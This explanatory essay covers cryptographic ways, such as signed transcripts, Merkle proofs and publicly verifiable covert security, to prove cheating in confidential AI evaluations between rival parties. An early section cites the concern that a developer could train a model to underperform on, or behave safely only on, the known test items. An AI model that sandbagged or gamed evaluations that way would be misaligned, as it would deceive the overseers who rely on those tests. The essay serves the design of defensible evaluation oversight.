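# Proving cheating in confidential AI evaluations to a judge who cannot see the secrets

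## The dispute and what a judge without access must be shown

An AI evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. In a confidential evaluation, the developer keeps the model's weights secret. These are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator writes the tests and keeps the test items and answer key secret. If the two are rivals, such as two governments under a treaty, each may suspect the other of cheating, and each may have a reason to make a false accusation. A judge who sees neither the weights nor the test items must then decide whom to believe.

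Both sides have practical reasons for secrecy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights of leading models as a massive investment with potentially dangerous uses. Test items stop being a reliable test once the developer has read them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the items could deliberately train the model to underperform on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Leaks also happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites evidence that benchmark data had leaked into training for roughly half of 31 models.

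Engineers can already run an evaluation that keeps both secrets. Trask and colleagues report a pilot in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered prompts that no model had ever processed. It ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model and tied the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the dataset. A separate problem is what the parties can do when such a run ends in a dispute.

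### A run with 500 test items

Suppose the evaluator has 500 multiple-choice items that test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The two parties have agreed that a model scoring 400 or more will stay off the market. The run goes like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, W. A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The evaluator publishes commitments to its items and its answer key.
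2. Both sign an agreement on scope: the evaluator will put each item to the model once and send no other queries.
3. Both load their secrets, in encrypted form, into a shared secure environment.
4. The model answers, a program compares the answers with the key, and only the score comes out. Say it is 388.

The developer wanted a score below 400. A hostile evaluator wanted one above it. Five accusations can follow.

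| Accusation | Accuser | What the accuser alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped weights | Evaluator | The developer committed to W but loaded other, weaker weights |
| Altered test items | Developer | The evaluator replaced items, or changed the answer key, after committing |
| Misreported score | Either | The run gave 388 and the other party announced a different number |
| Queries outside the agreed scope | Developer | The evaluator sent 740 queries instead of 500, some of them meant to copy the model |
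| Contradictory signed statements | Either | The other party signed "388" for one audience and "412" for another, about the same run |

Some of these claims can look true when they aren't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers often modify a model between the version that outside evaluators see and the version that customers get. If the released model is much better at cyberattacks than a score of 388 suggests, the developer may have swapped in a different model for the evaluation, or may only have updated the model afterwards. A dispute over the score can also depend on who graded the outputs. In the Gemini pilot, staff of AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, graded the model's outputs themselves, so a developer contesting the result would have been disputing their judgement rather than the enclave's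 arithmetic.

### Why the judge cannot simply look

Showing the judge W and the 500 items in private creates two problems. A panel drawn from several states is close to the audience both parties are hiding their secrets from, and its members can't be made to forget a test question they have seen. The ruling also has to persuade people who were not in the room, and they would have no evidence beyond the judge's word.

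Even a perfectly discreet judge would have trouble knowing what to look at. If the evaluator alleges that the developer swapped the weights, the developer can hand over the genuine weights W after having run different ones. The judge would find that W matches the published commitment, but this wouldn't show which weights the machine used during the evaluation.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that external evaluations relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting adversarially. The Gemini pilot replaced some of that trust with hardware, but not all of it. The engineers could not remove all proprietary code from the model's software, so AVERI accepted an arrangement in which nobody outside Google could inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. That seems reasonable among partners, but in a dispute between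 rivals the judge would be relying partly on the accused party.

### Knowing that the other side cheated, and proving it

Suppose the developer's meter counts 740 queries, so the developer knows that the evaluator broke the agreement. The developer prints the log and takes it to the judge, but the log is a text file that the developer could have made up.

*Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) addresses the gap between detecting cheating and proving it to others. It extends an earlier model, covert security, which guarantees that an honest party detects cheating with some fixed probability, on the theory that fear of being caught keeps people honest. In the paper's example, Alice cheats and Bob notices, but Bob cannot persuade Charlie because he could have forged a transcript that looks just like a real exchange with a cheating Alice. Alice therefore loses her reputation only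 with Bob. Asharov and Orlandi point out that this matters most when the parties are unequal, as when a citizen catches a powerful company cheating but has no proof to show a court. A small testing institute facing a large developer is in much the same position.

Encrypting the conversation doesn't by itself prove to a judge who wrote a message. An ordinary secure web connection protects each message with a code computed from a key that both ends share. When the evaluator receives a message with a valid code, it knows that the developer sent it, because only the two of them have the key and the evaluator didn't write the message itself. The judge, however, can't rule out that the evaluator wrote it. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, make the same distinction for nuclear test-ban inspectors who send readings from tablets: a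 shared-key code shows the recipient that the data are intact, but it can't stop an inspector from later denying having sent them.

Public disputes between AI companies and governments show what happens without a shared form of proof, although they concern distillation (training one model on another's outputs) rather than evaluations. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged, based on its own counts, that a campaign had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). When US officials made a similar charge about another Chinese model that summer, researchers objected that evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026,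 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The accusations may well be true, but an outsider who trusts neither government has little evidence for judging them.

### Three demands on the evidence

The honest party needs a certificate of cheating, which is evidence that anyone can check and that names the party who broke the rules. It must meet three requirements.

1. Whenever an honest party detects cheating, its certificate convinces the judge. Cryptographers call this accountability.
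2. Nobody can produce a valid certificate against a party who followed the rules. This is defamation-freeness.
3. The certificate reveals no secret to anyone who reads it, including the accused.

Each of these is easy to meet alone, but meeting all three together is hard. A judge could satisfy accountability by upholding every complaint, or defamation-freeness by dismissing every complaint. Accountability covers only cheating that someone has detected.

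The proof must also keep the evaluator's secrets from the accused. Suppose the evaluator can prove that the developer cheated on item 37, but only by publishing that item. The proof might be convincing and impossible to forge, but it would still give the developer a test item. A developer could even cheat on purpose, a little at a time, to collect items from the accusations. Asharov and Orlandi rule this out by requiring, in their definition of security, that the honest party send the certificate to the cheater. A protocol that leaks anything at that point does not meet the definition. They also show how a careless design can break defamation-freeness. If a party proves its case by publishing the key to an encrypted message, it may be able to find a different key that decrypts the same message to something incriminating.

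A simpler version of this problem arose earlier in arms control. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described monitoring equipment shared by two states that each expect the other to lie. The data could be forged undetectably only if all the parties colluded, and outside arbiters could verify that the data were authentic. His scheme kept no part of the data secret from any participant, whereas a confidential evaluation must provide the same assurances while hiding the data.

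### The basic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues require a hash function for which nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to a file that produces it, or find two files with the same fingerprint. Under the common hash function SHA-256, the text "abc" gives 64 characters beginning "ba7816bf". A weights file of several hundred gigabytes also gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a very different fingerprint.

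A plain hash is a poor way to hide a short secret. If the answer to item 203 is "C" and the evaluator publishes the hash of "C", the developer can hash all four letters and compare. So the evaluator picks a long random number *r* and publishes

$$c = H(r, \text{C})$$

where *H* is the hash function. This is a *commitment*. To open it later, the evaluator reveals *r* and "C", and anyone can recompute *c*. The commitment is hiding, because without *r* the developer learns nothing useful from *c*, and binding, because the evaluator cannot find another *r* that makes *c* open to "B". *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) uses the hiding property in its security proof by replacing a commitment to the real secret with a commitment to 0; the other party can't tell. Binding only stops the evaluator from changing its mind, of course. If the answer key was wrong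 from the start, the commitment fixes the wrong key.

A single commitment to all 500 items would force the evaluator to reveal all of them in order to reveal one. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. Take four items with commitments $c_1$ to $c_4$. The evaluator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together, and publishes only the last value, the root:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(c_1, c_2),\, H(c_3, c_4)\big)$$

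To show that item 3 was in the set, the evaluator opens $c_3$ and supplies $c_4$ and $H(c_1, c_2)$. The judge recomputes the root and learns nothing about the other three items. With 500 items, padded to 512, the evaluator supplies nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

A *digital signature* solves the problem of the typed log. The signer has a private key and a matching public key. As NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) explains, only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, anyone with the public key can check it, and the recipient can use it as evidence to a third party. A shared-key code can't provide that evidence. The developer might hold two messages from the evaluator about run 17, one giving the score as 388 and the other as 412. If both carry valid signatures, the judge needs nothing else to find a contradiction. Signing is slower than computing a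 shared-key code, and Mukhortova and Afonin suggest keeping signatures for critical evidence and using the faster codes for bulk data. For a run of 500 questions, the extra time hardly matters.

The judge also has to know whose key it is. Otherwise the developer could generate a new pair of keys, sign an absurd statement and claim that the keys are the evaluator's. A *key registry* is a public list that ties each public key to a party, and Asharov and Orlandi hold that their problem cannot be solved without some way to identify the parties publicly. Whoever runs the registry could also cheat. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a registry for an international monitoring body whose member states did not trust one another. Several operators had to request the same certificate before the system would issue it, so no single person could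 enter a false key. Such registries are in routine use. In April 2026 the CTBTO, the nuclear test-ban treaty's organisation, was training station operators to generate keys and request certificates. Even with a registry, a signature shows only that a key was used, so an accused party can always claim that somebody stole it. NIST therefore makes the signer responsible for guarding the private key.

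The last tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Suppose Ana has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

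A video of the session would convince nobody else, though, because Ana and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Ben has the same problem the developer had with its query log. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover takes the coin tosses from a hash of her own opening message, so she has no partner to conspire with. Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023), in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, note that this also makes the proof publicly verifiable, meaning that someone who took no part can check it. But the prover can now retry in private until she gets lucky tosses, so a one-in-a-million chance of successful cheating is no longer safe, and designers make the odds astronomically small.

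In the evaluation, this would let the evaluator prove that the developer's signed answer to item 203 disagrees with the committed key, without showing the item or the key. The evaluator must have committed to the key, and the developer must have signed its answer, before the dispute began. Otherwise, the evaluator could not tie the proof to a fixed key and a fixed answer.

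## Signed transcripts and commitments

The simplest certificate of cheating is a statement the cheater signed. If every message in a run carries its sender's signature, each party finishes with a signed transcript, a file of statements that the other can't easily disown. A judge can check the signatures using only the public keys in the registry.

Suppose each item in the 500-item run takes four messages: the evaluator's question, the developer's receipt, the developer's answer and the evaluator's receipt. One more message gives the score, for a total of 2,001. The sender of each message signs a commitment to the text and sends the text separately in encrypted form, so none of the signed messages has to reveal a test item or an answer to the judge.

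### What each message must contain

The developer's answer to item 203 is message 811. If the developer signed only the letter "C", the signature would be nearly worthless as evidence, because the developer probably signed "C" more than a hundred times that day. The signature has to cover the context as well:

$$m_k = \big(\text{parties},\ \text{run},\ k,\ H(m_{k-1}),\ \text{input commitments},\ \text{content}\big)$$

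Here *k* is the step number and $H(m_{k-1})$ is the hash of the previous message. The input commitments are the ones the parties published for the weights, items and answer key. Each field prevents a particular fraud that would be possible without it.

| Missing field | What a dishonest party can do |
|---|---|
| Parties | The developer takes the evaluator's "run 17: 388" and its "run 17: 412", which concerned another company's model, and presents them as a contradiction |
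| Run identifier | The evaluator presents answers from a rehearsal in June as answers from the real run in September |
| Step number | The evaluator presents the "C" that answered item 12 as the answer to item 203, where "C" is wrong |
| Hash of the previous message | The evaluator pairs the developer's answer with a different question |
| Input commitments | The developer says later that its answers came from a model other than W |

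Every signature in the table is genuine, and in the first row the evaluator did nothing wrong. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1996) gives the general rule that a message's interpretation should depend only on its content, so a judge who reads message 811 shouldn't have to ask either party what it was about.

Asharov and Orlandi found a less obvious case of a missing field. In their protocol, one party prepares replies to two possible challenges, and the other secretly picks one. If the signature didn't cover which challenge the reply answers, a cheater could give the same harmless reply to both, and the transcript would look fine to a judge.

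### Two signatures for the same step

Equivocation, which means signing two incompatible statements for the same step, is the easiest kind of cheating to prove. The judge checks that both signatures are valid under the same party's registered key, that the run and step number match, and that the contents differ. If all three hold, the signer broke the rules.

The judge can detect conflicting commitments without opening them. Suppose the evaluator signs one commitment to the answer key at the start of run 17 and sends a different signed commitment to another participant. The judge sees two different strings where the rules allow only one. Both strings might hide the same key, since committing to it again with a fresh random number produces a different string. The rules therefore have to make signing a second, different commitment an offence in itself.

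A rule this strict could convict an honest party by accident. If the developer's computer crashes after sending message 811 and makes a new commitment when it restarts, the developer has signed two versions of step 811. To prevent this, the software must save each message before sending it, and after a crash it must resend exactly the same bytes.

The same reasoning settles the complaint about 740 queries. Suppose the evaluator has to number and sign every query, and the developer's software answers only signed queries. To get a 501st answer, the evaluator must either sign a query numbered 501, which contradicts the limit of 500 in the signed agreement, or reuse an earlier number for a new query, which is equivocation. If it resends an old query unchanged, the software returns the old answer. The developer can prove the violation with the signed agreement and one or two short messages, without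 anyone having to trust its log.

### Disclosing one message out of 2,001

Each message contains the hash of the one before it, so a signature on the last message fixes everything earlier. But to prove from this chain that message 811 belongs to the run, the developer would have to hand over all 1,190 later messages so that the judge could follow the hashes to the signed last message.

A Merkle tree over the same messages lets the developer prove what one message said with much less data. Both parties sign the tree's root when the run finishes. With 2,001 messages, padded to 2,048, the developer supplies message 811 and eleven hashes totaling 352 bytes, and the other 2,000 messages stay private.

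*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, extends the idea to a log that is still growing. The log's keeper can prove that a given entry is still there and that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. In benchmarks, their implementation recorded more than 1,750 events a second and handled more than 8,000 audits a second, far more than an evaluation would need.

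Someone who discloses only part of a record can quote it misleadingly. To prevent this, the fragment must appear in the record in the context that the discloser claims, a property that *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) calls context integrity. Suppose the evaluator signs "388" and then signs a correction to "391". An accuser could disclose the first message with a valid Merkle proof and omit the second. The fields in each message help because they fix its place in the run, but the agreement must also specify whether corrections are allowed and which message counts as final.

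### Why an encrypted web session proves nothing to outsiders

Evaluators often query models over the internet through TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS uses a digital signature, but the signature covers only the setup of the connection, not the messages that follow, so a recorded session does not on its own prove to a judge what the model answered.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the opening exchange in TLS 1.3, the current version. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends $g^x$, where *g* is a public value. The server picks a secret number *y*, sends $g^y$, and then signs the record of the exchange, which proves to the client that it has reached the right server. Both sides derive their encryption keys from $g^{xy}$, which they can compute but an eavesdropper can't.

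Neither side signs anything after the opening exchange, so the questions and answers have only shared-key protection. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the client can forge any session data. An evaluator could keep a genuine opening exchange, including its signature, and attach an invented conversation. A screenshot is no better, and Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018) call such evidence trivial to falsify. In *TLS-N*, they proposed adding non-repudiation to TLS so that a user could prove to others what a website had sent.

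If the server's operator won't sign, the client can bring in a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version in which the client and the notary jointly carry out the client's side of the session, so that neither can complete it alone. Only the client can read the conversation, and at the end the notary signs a commitment to it. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the client can later redact parts of the conversation and show the rest to several people. The overhead is moderate. Over a wide-area network, Zhang and colleagues' system took 2.85 seconds for the opening exchange and 2.52 seconds for the query, plus 3 to 13 seconds to generate zero-knowledge proofs for their sample applications.

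A judge who accepts such a record has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the client, because together they could forge it. Two parties designing an evaluation together can avoid having to trust a notary by signing their messages. A notary is more useful afterwards, when an evaluator wants evidence of how the developer's public service behaves and the developer doesn't want to help.

### Seismic stations on a rival's territory

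Cold War arms control had the same difficulty with shared keys. In the early 1970s, Sandia was working on seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Simmons recounts in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the Soviets had to be able to read everything the stations transmitted, because otherwise the United States could have used the stations to send out more than the treaty allowed. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets couldn't forge readings to hide a test.

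Nobody had yet published public-key cryptography, so in 1972 Simmons and two colleagues settled on a compromise. The station sent its data unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from the whole message with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once, but they had to wait for the Americans to hand over the key before checking that the code concealed nothing.

Public-key methods removed the wait. The Americans would seal a secret key inside the sensor package in its borehole, where tampering would erase the key, and give the Soviets the matching key to read its messages. Each message would include the station's identity, the date, the time and a message number. The Soviets could read a message before it left the country but could not forge one.

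Simmons then pointed out that this still didn't help in a dispute. The Americans knew the secret key, so they could have produced an incriminating message themselves, and the Soviets could dismiss any real one as a fabrication. The scheme was good enough if the United States only needed to convince itself before leaving the treaty, but not if it had to persuade the United Nations.

The solution was to use three keys. The host, the monitor and an arbiter would each build and install a device with its own secret key, and the data would pass through all three devices. No party could forge a message alone. The host couldn't escape blame by publishing its key, because the other two keys would still protect the data from forgery. If everyone else conspired against the monitor, it would still know the truth but be unable to prove it, which was already its position under the simpler design.

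In a confidential evaluation, too, the developer can call the score a forgery if a program in the shared environment signs it with a key that only the evaluator controls. A score signed separately with the developer's key, the evaluator's key and a third party's key is much harder to dismiss.

More signatures also bring a risk, because a signature can hide a message, as Simmons (1985) showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. Some schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. A signer can replace that number with chosen data, which an accomplice who knows the signing key can extract, while everyone else sees an ordinary valid signature. In one scheme Simmons analysed, the hidden message could be as long as the visible one. A model's weights are far too large to leak this way in 2,001 messages, but an answer key of 500 letters from A to D takes up only 125 bytes. At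 32 hidden bytes per signature, a signing program that could see the answer key could leak it in four signatures.

### The test-ban network today

The monitoring network of the treaty that eventually followed signs its data routinely. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia report from 1996, recommended public-key authentication because many states would have to rely on the same data. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes how Sandia engineers signed messages at a station that samples the air for radioactive particles and verified them at a data centre. They also authenticated commands sent to the station, so that nobody could reconfigure it by impersonating the centre. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*, 307 of the planned 321 facilities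 were sending a total of 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna by September 2025.

For treaty sensors more generally, Sandia National Laboratories (2019) set out three rules: sign all data at the source, include a counter that goes up with every message, and destroy the private key if anyone opens the case. The counter serves the same purpose as the step number in the evaluation. Without it, someone could delete an incriminating message or replay a harmless one undetected.

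The network is good evidence that rival states can run signed transcripts at scale for years. It doesn't show that they can do so while keeping the contents secret, because the treaty makes the stations' data available to member states (CTBTO, 2025). A closer match is the Red Box, a device still in development when PNNL (2014), a US national laboratory, described it. It signs readings from arms-control sensors and gives them first to the host, who can review them and remove sensitive parts before passing them on. The monitor can still confirm that the rest is authentic. An evaluator does much the same when disclosing one message from a Merkle tree.

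### PeerReview

Two contradictory signed statements can prove cheating only if someone compares them. If the evaluator signs "388" for the developer and "412" for its own government, and the two never compare the figures, the contradiction stays hidden. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, a system that makes such comparisons automatically among computers whose owners don't trust one another.

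Each computer keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. Entry *k* has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ and content $c_k$, and its hash includes the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_k = H\big(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\big)$$

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. With every message, the sender includes a signed copy of $s_k$ and $h_k$, which was 156 bytes long in their implementation. By signing it, the sender commits to its whole log up to that point. The recipient returns a signed receipt, so neither can later leave the message out of its log without risking exposure.

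Other computers act as witnesses, collecting the signed hashes that a computer has given to different partners and requesting the log entries that connect them. A computer that kept a single honest log can always supply these entries, but one that kept separate logs for Alice and Bob can't, and its own signatures are then evidence against it. The witnesses also rerun the computer's program on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs.

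Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between a computer that is *exposed*, because someone holds proof against it, and one that is *suspected*, because it hasn't replied. Silence never counts as proof, because a slow network can look like a refusal to reply. Suspicion lasts until the computer answers, and meanwhile other computers can stop dealing with it. An adjudicator could treat a developer who stops replying after item 300 in the same way, by passing on the unanswered question and giving the developer a chance to reply.

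In one test, three computers in an email system falsely denied holding a stored file. The system exposed them after their first false reply, even though the computer that had stored the file and the one that asked for it were never online at the same time.

PeerReview raised the average time for a minimal file server request from 78 microseconds to 1,624, mostly because of the signatures. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, since each server was also rechecking the work of two others. In the email system, network traffic per computer rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second with five witnesses each. For an evaluation, signing is a small part of the overhead. At the speed measured in 2007, signing and checking 2,001 messages would take about a second and a half.

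The rechecking is harder to carry over to AI evaluations because it works only if a program always gives the same output for the same input and the witness can see those inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving any component that handles keys or readable private data out of the audit. In an AI evaluation, that would exclude the model and the test items, which are what the dispute is about. The logs and the checks for equivocation are still useful without rechecking, and the designers suggest using the log alone in some settings, such as a contested election where a court could inspect it.

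### A flawless transcript of a false answer

Suppose the model with weights W would correctly answer "B" to item 203, but the developer wants a lower score and substitutes "C". The developer signs "C" with the right run number, step number, previous hash and commitment to W, and signs nothing else for that step. Every check in this section passes. The signature proves that the developer gave "C" as the model's answer, but not that the model produced it.

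Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same limit with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log can be perfectly consistent, and only an outside source, such as a second station or a satellite image, would reveal the false report. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that many stations in the test-ban network cover overlapping areas, so hiding an explosion would take more than one false reading. But an evaluation has only one set of weights W, and the developer won't let anyone else run it.

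Even when the honest party detects the substitution, signing every message isn't enough. A cheater can stop before signing anything incriminating, and publishing the transcript can reveal the honest party's secrets. To convict the developer over item 203, the evaluator needs evidence about the computation that turned W and the question into an answer.

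## Publicly verifiable covert security: definitions and the first protocol

In a *secure two-party computation*, two parties compute a result from their secret inputs by exchanging encrypted messages, and neither learns anything except the result. Signing those messages gives stronger evidence than signing a list of answers, because the messages carry out the computation and a signed record of them can show that a party computed the wrong thing.

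In the grading step of the 500-item run, the developer holds the model's 500 answers and the evaluator holds the answer key. They want to learn only how many answers match the key. In the protocol below, the developer prepares the computation, and the evaluator checks and runs it.

### Catching cheaters with a fixed probability

Cryptographers traditionally design protocols to withstand either a semi-honest opponent, which follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages, or a malicious one, which may deviate from the instructions in any way. According to Asharov and Orlandi, protocols secure against malicious opponents were orders of magnitude slower in 2012 than those secure only against semi-honest ones.

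In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle course. Their covert opponent is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, which they thought described many business, political and diplomatic settings. A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest party detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The designer chooses ε, and a higher value requires more computation.

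Aumann and Lindell explain why two simpler definitions fail. The first considers only opponents whose messages look like an honest party's. It gives no protection against an opponent who will accept a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, and the honest party may have no practical way to detect a difference even where one exists. The second requires the honest party to catch every dishonest opponent with probability ε. But an opponent who cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in half of all runs, so the probability of catching it has to depend on how often it cheats.

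The formal definition compares the protocol with an imaginary version in which both parties give their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy person, who returns the result. The protocol is secure if a dishonest party can't achieve anything in the real version that it couldn't achieve in the imaginary one. For covert security, a party in the imaginary version may also tell the trusted person that it wants to cheat, and the trusted person then tosses a weighted coin.

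- With probability ε, the trusted person tells the honest party about the attempt, and the cheater learns nothing about the honest party's input.
- With probability 1 − ε, the cheater learns the honest party's whole input and decides what result the honest party gets.

This is the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, and Asharov and Orlandi build on it. It is still a weak guarantee for an AI evaluation. With ε at 50%, a developer who cheats has an even chance of getting the complete answer key and choosing its own score. The trusted person also accepts any input a party provides, so a developer who supplies answers from a weaker model hasn't cheated under this definition.

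Covert security also leaves the gap described earlier: the honest party knows about the cheating but can't prove it to a judge.

### Why signing every message isn't enough

Signing every message of a covert protocol doesn't close this gap. Asharov and Orlandi show how the two problems mentioned earlier arise.

A developer that cheats can avoid leaving evidence by quitting when it is about to be caught. Covert protocols usually catch cheaters with a spot check called *cut-and-choose*. The developer prepares three sealed copies of the grading program, the evaluator picks two at random, and the developer has to open them. If copy 2 is rigged and the evaluator picks copies 1 and 3, the developer opens them and gets away with it. If the evaluator picks copy 2, the developer stops replying instead of signing an opening that would convict it, and blames a power cut. The evaluator will suspect cheating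 but has nothing to show a judge.

Proving the cheating can also reveal the victim's secrets. Suppose the evaluator encrypts its 500 answers with a scheme that lets the developer compute on them without reading them. The developer cheats, and the signed message that proves it is encrypted under the same key as the answers. To show the judge what the message contains, the evaluator has to publish its decryption key. The developer can then use that key to decrypt all 500 answers, which were sent at the start of the transcript.

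### The definition

Asharov and Orlandi define a publicly verifiable protocol as a triple (π, Blame, Judgement), where π is the protocol the parties run, and Blame and Judgement are algorithms for dealing with cheating.

*Blame* takes everything the honest party saw during the run, including its own input and random numbers, and produces a certificate. *Judgement* takes a certificate and outputs either the identity of the guilty party or "none". It needs no other input, so anyone can run it without the accuser's help.

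The triple must satisfy three conditions against every opponent with realistic computing power. In the formulas, μ(*n*) is a *negligible* probability, which shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the key length *n* grows.

**Simulatability with ε-deterrence.** The protocol π meets the covert definition above with deterrence factor ε, even though the honest party sends its certificate to the cheater whenever it detects cheating.

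**Accountability.** If the honest party outputs "party *i* cheated", then

$$\Pr[\text{Judgement}(\text{Cert}) = \text{id}_i] > 1 - \mu(n)$$

**Defamation-freeness.** If party *j* is honest, then for any certificate Cert\* that an opponent manages to produce after interacting with *j*,

$$\Pr[\text{Judgement}(\text{Cert}^*) = \text{id}_j] < \mu(n)$$

The first condition keeps the certificate from leaking the honest party's input. To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers describe a *simulator*, a program that fabricates everything the cheater would see in a real run. When the honest party catches the cheater, the simulator is told only that this happened and has no access to the honest party's input. If it can still fabricate a certificate that the cheater can't tell from a real one, then a real certificate can't reveal anything about that input. The honest party can therefore safely publish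 the certificate, since even the cheater, who is best placed to exploit it, can't learn anything about the input from it.

Accountability doesn't cover a developer who stops participating. The evaluator then outputs "abort" and gets no certificate, much as PeerReview's witnesses could suspect a silent computer but not expose it. The parties would have to specify separately in their agreement what happens to someone who keeps aborting.

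A protocol with full security against malicious opponents automatically meets the definition, with ε almost equal to 1. No attempt to cheat can succeed in such a protocol, so Blame never runs and Judgement can output "none" on every input.

### Garbled circuits

Asharov and Orlandi's protocol uses Andrew Yao's method for computing on secret inputs. The parties first write the function as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

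Suppose the developer holds bit *a*, the evaluator holds bit *b*, and they want to compute *a* AND *b*. The developer chooses two random keys for each wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It calls them $A_0, A_1$ for its own input, $B_0, B_1$ for the evaluator's and $C_0, C_1$ for the output. It then encrypts the correct output key under each pair of input keys:

| *a* | *b* | What the developer encrypts | Keys needed to decrypt it |
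|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_0$ and $B_0$ |
| 0 | 1 | $C_0$ | $A_0$ and $B_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_1$ and $B_0$ |
| 1 | 1 | $C_1$ | $A_1$ and $B_1$ |

The developer shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them with the one key that matches its own bit. If the evaluator also has the one key that matches *b*, it can decrypt exactly one ciphertext, which gives it an output key. This key looks like a random string, so the evaluator can't tell whether the output is 0 or 1. The evaluator uses the key as an input to the next gate and continues through the circuit. The developer supplies a list showing which key means 0 and which means 1 only for the final outputs.

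A circuit that compares 500 answers with a key and counts the matches needs roughly 4,000 gates. At four 16-byte ciphertexts per gate, the garbled version is about 250 kilobytes. According to *On the Security of the “Free-XOR” Technique*, one later technique cuts the ciphertexts per gate to three, and another eliminates them for XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ. XOR gates make up about three quarters of the grading circuit, so the two techniques together reduce the garbled version to around 50 kilobytes.

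Garbling the model itself would take far more data. A small model with a billion weights does at least a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it produces. If each multiplication of 8-bit numbers takes at least 64 AND gates, the garbled circuit comes to about three terabytes per fragment, even with both savings. Two parties could easily use garbled circuits to grade answers, but for now they'd need another method to prove that W produced them.

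### Oblivious transfer

The evaluator still needs the key for its own bit. It can't ask for $B_1$ without telling the developer that *b* is 1. The developer can't send both keys either, because the evaluator could then try both values of *b* and learn more than the result.

*Oblivious transfer* solves this. A sender has two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and a receiver has a choice bit $b$. The receiver gets $m_b$ and learns nothing about the other message, and the sender doesn't learn $b$.

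The version that Asharov and Orlandi adapt works like this:

1. The sender publishes two pairs of numbers, $(g_0, h_0)$ and $(g_1, h_1)$. It makes the second pair by raising both numbers in the first to a secret power α, and proves in zero knowledge that it did so.
2. The receiver picks a random number *r* and sends back $(g, h) = (g_b^r, h_b^r)$.
3. The sender encrypts $m_0$ so that decrypting it takes the power that turns $(g_0, h_0)$ into $(g, h)$. It encrypts $m_1$ so that decrypting it takes the power that turns $(g_1, h_1)$ into $(g, h)$. It sends both.
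4. The receiver decrypts $m_b$ with *r*.

The sender can't work out *b*, because the receiver could have produced the same reply by raising either pair to some power. The receiver knows only one of the two powers. To find the other, it would have to work out α from the published numbers, which is believed to be infeasible in a suitable group.

### Signed oblivious transfer

Oblivious transfer also stops a cheating developer from aborting after it learns which copies the evaluator wants to inspect. The developer puts its replies to every possible choice into the transfer, and the evaluator collects one without revealing which. The developer can still abort beforehand, but only without knowing whether its cheating would have been detected.

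Asharov and Orlandi introduced *signed oblivious transfer* to turn the collected reply into evidence. The receiver gets $m_b$ and a signature on the pair $(b, m_b)$.

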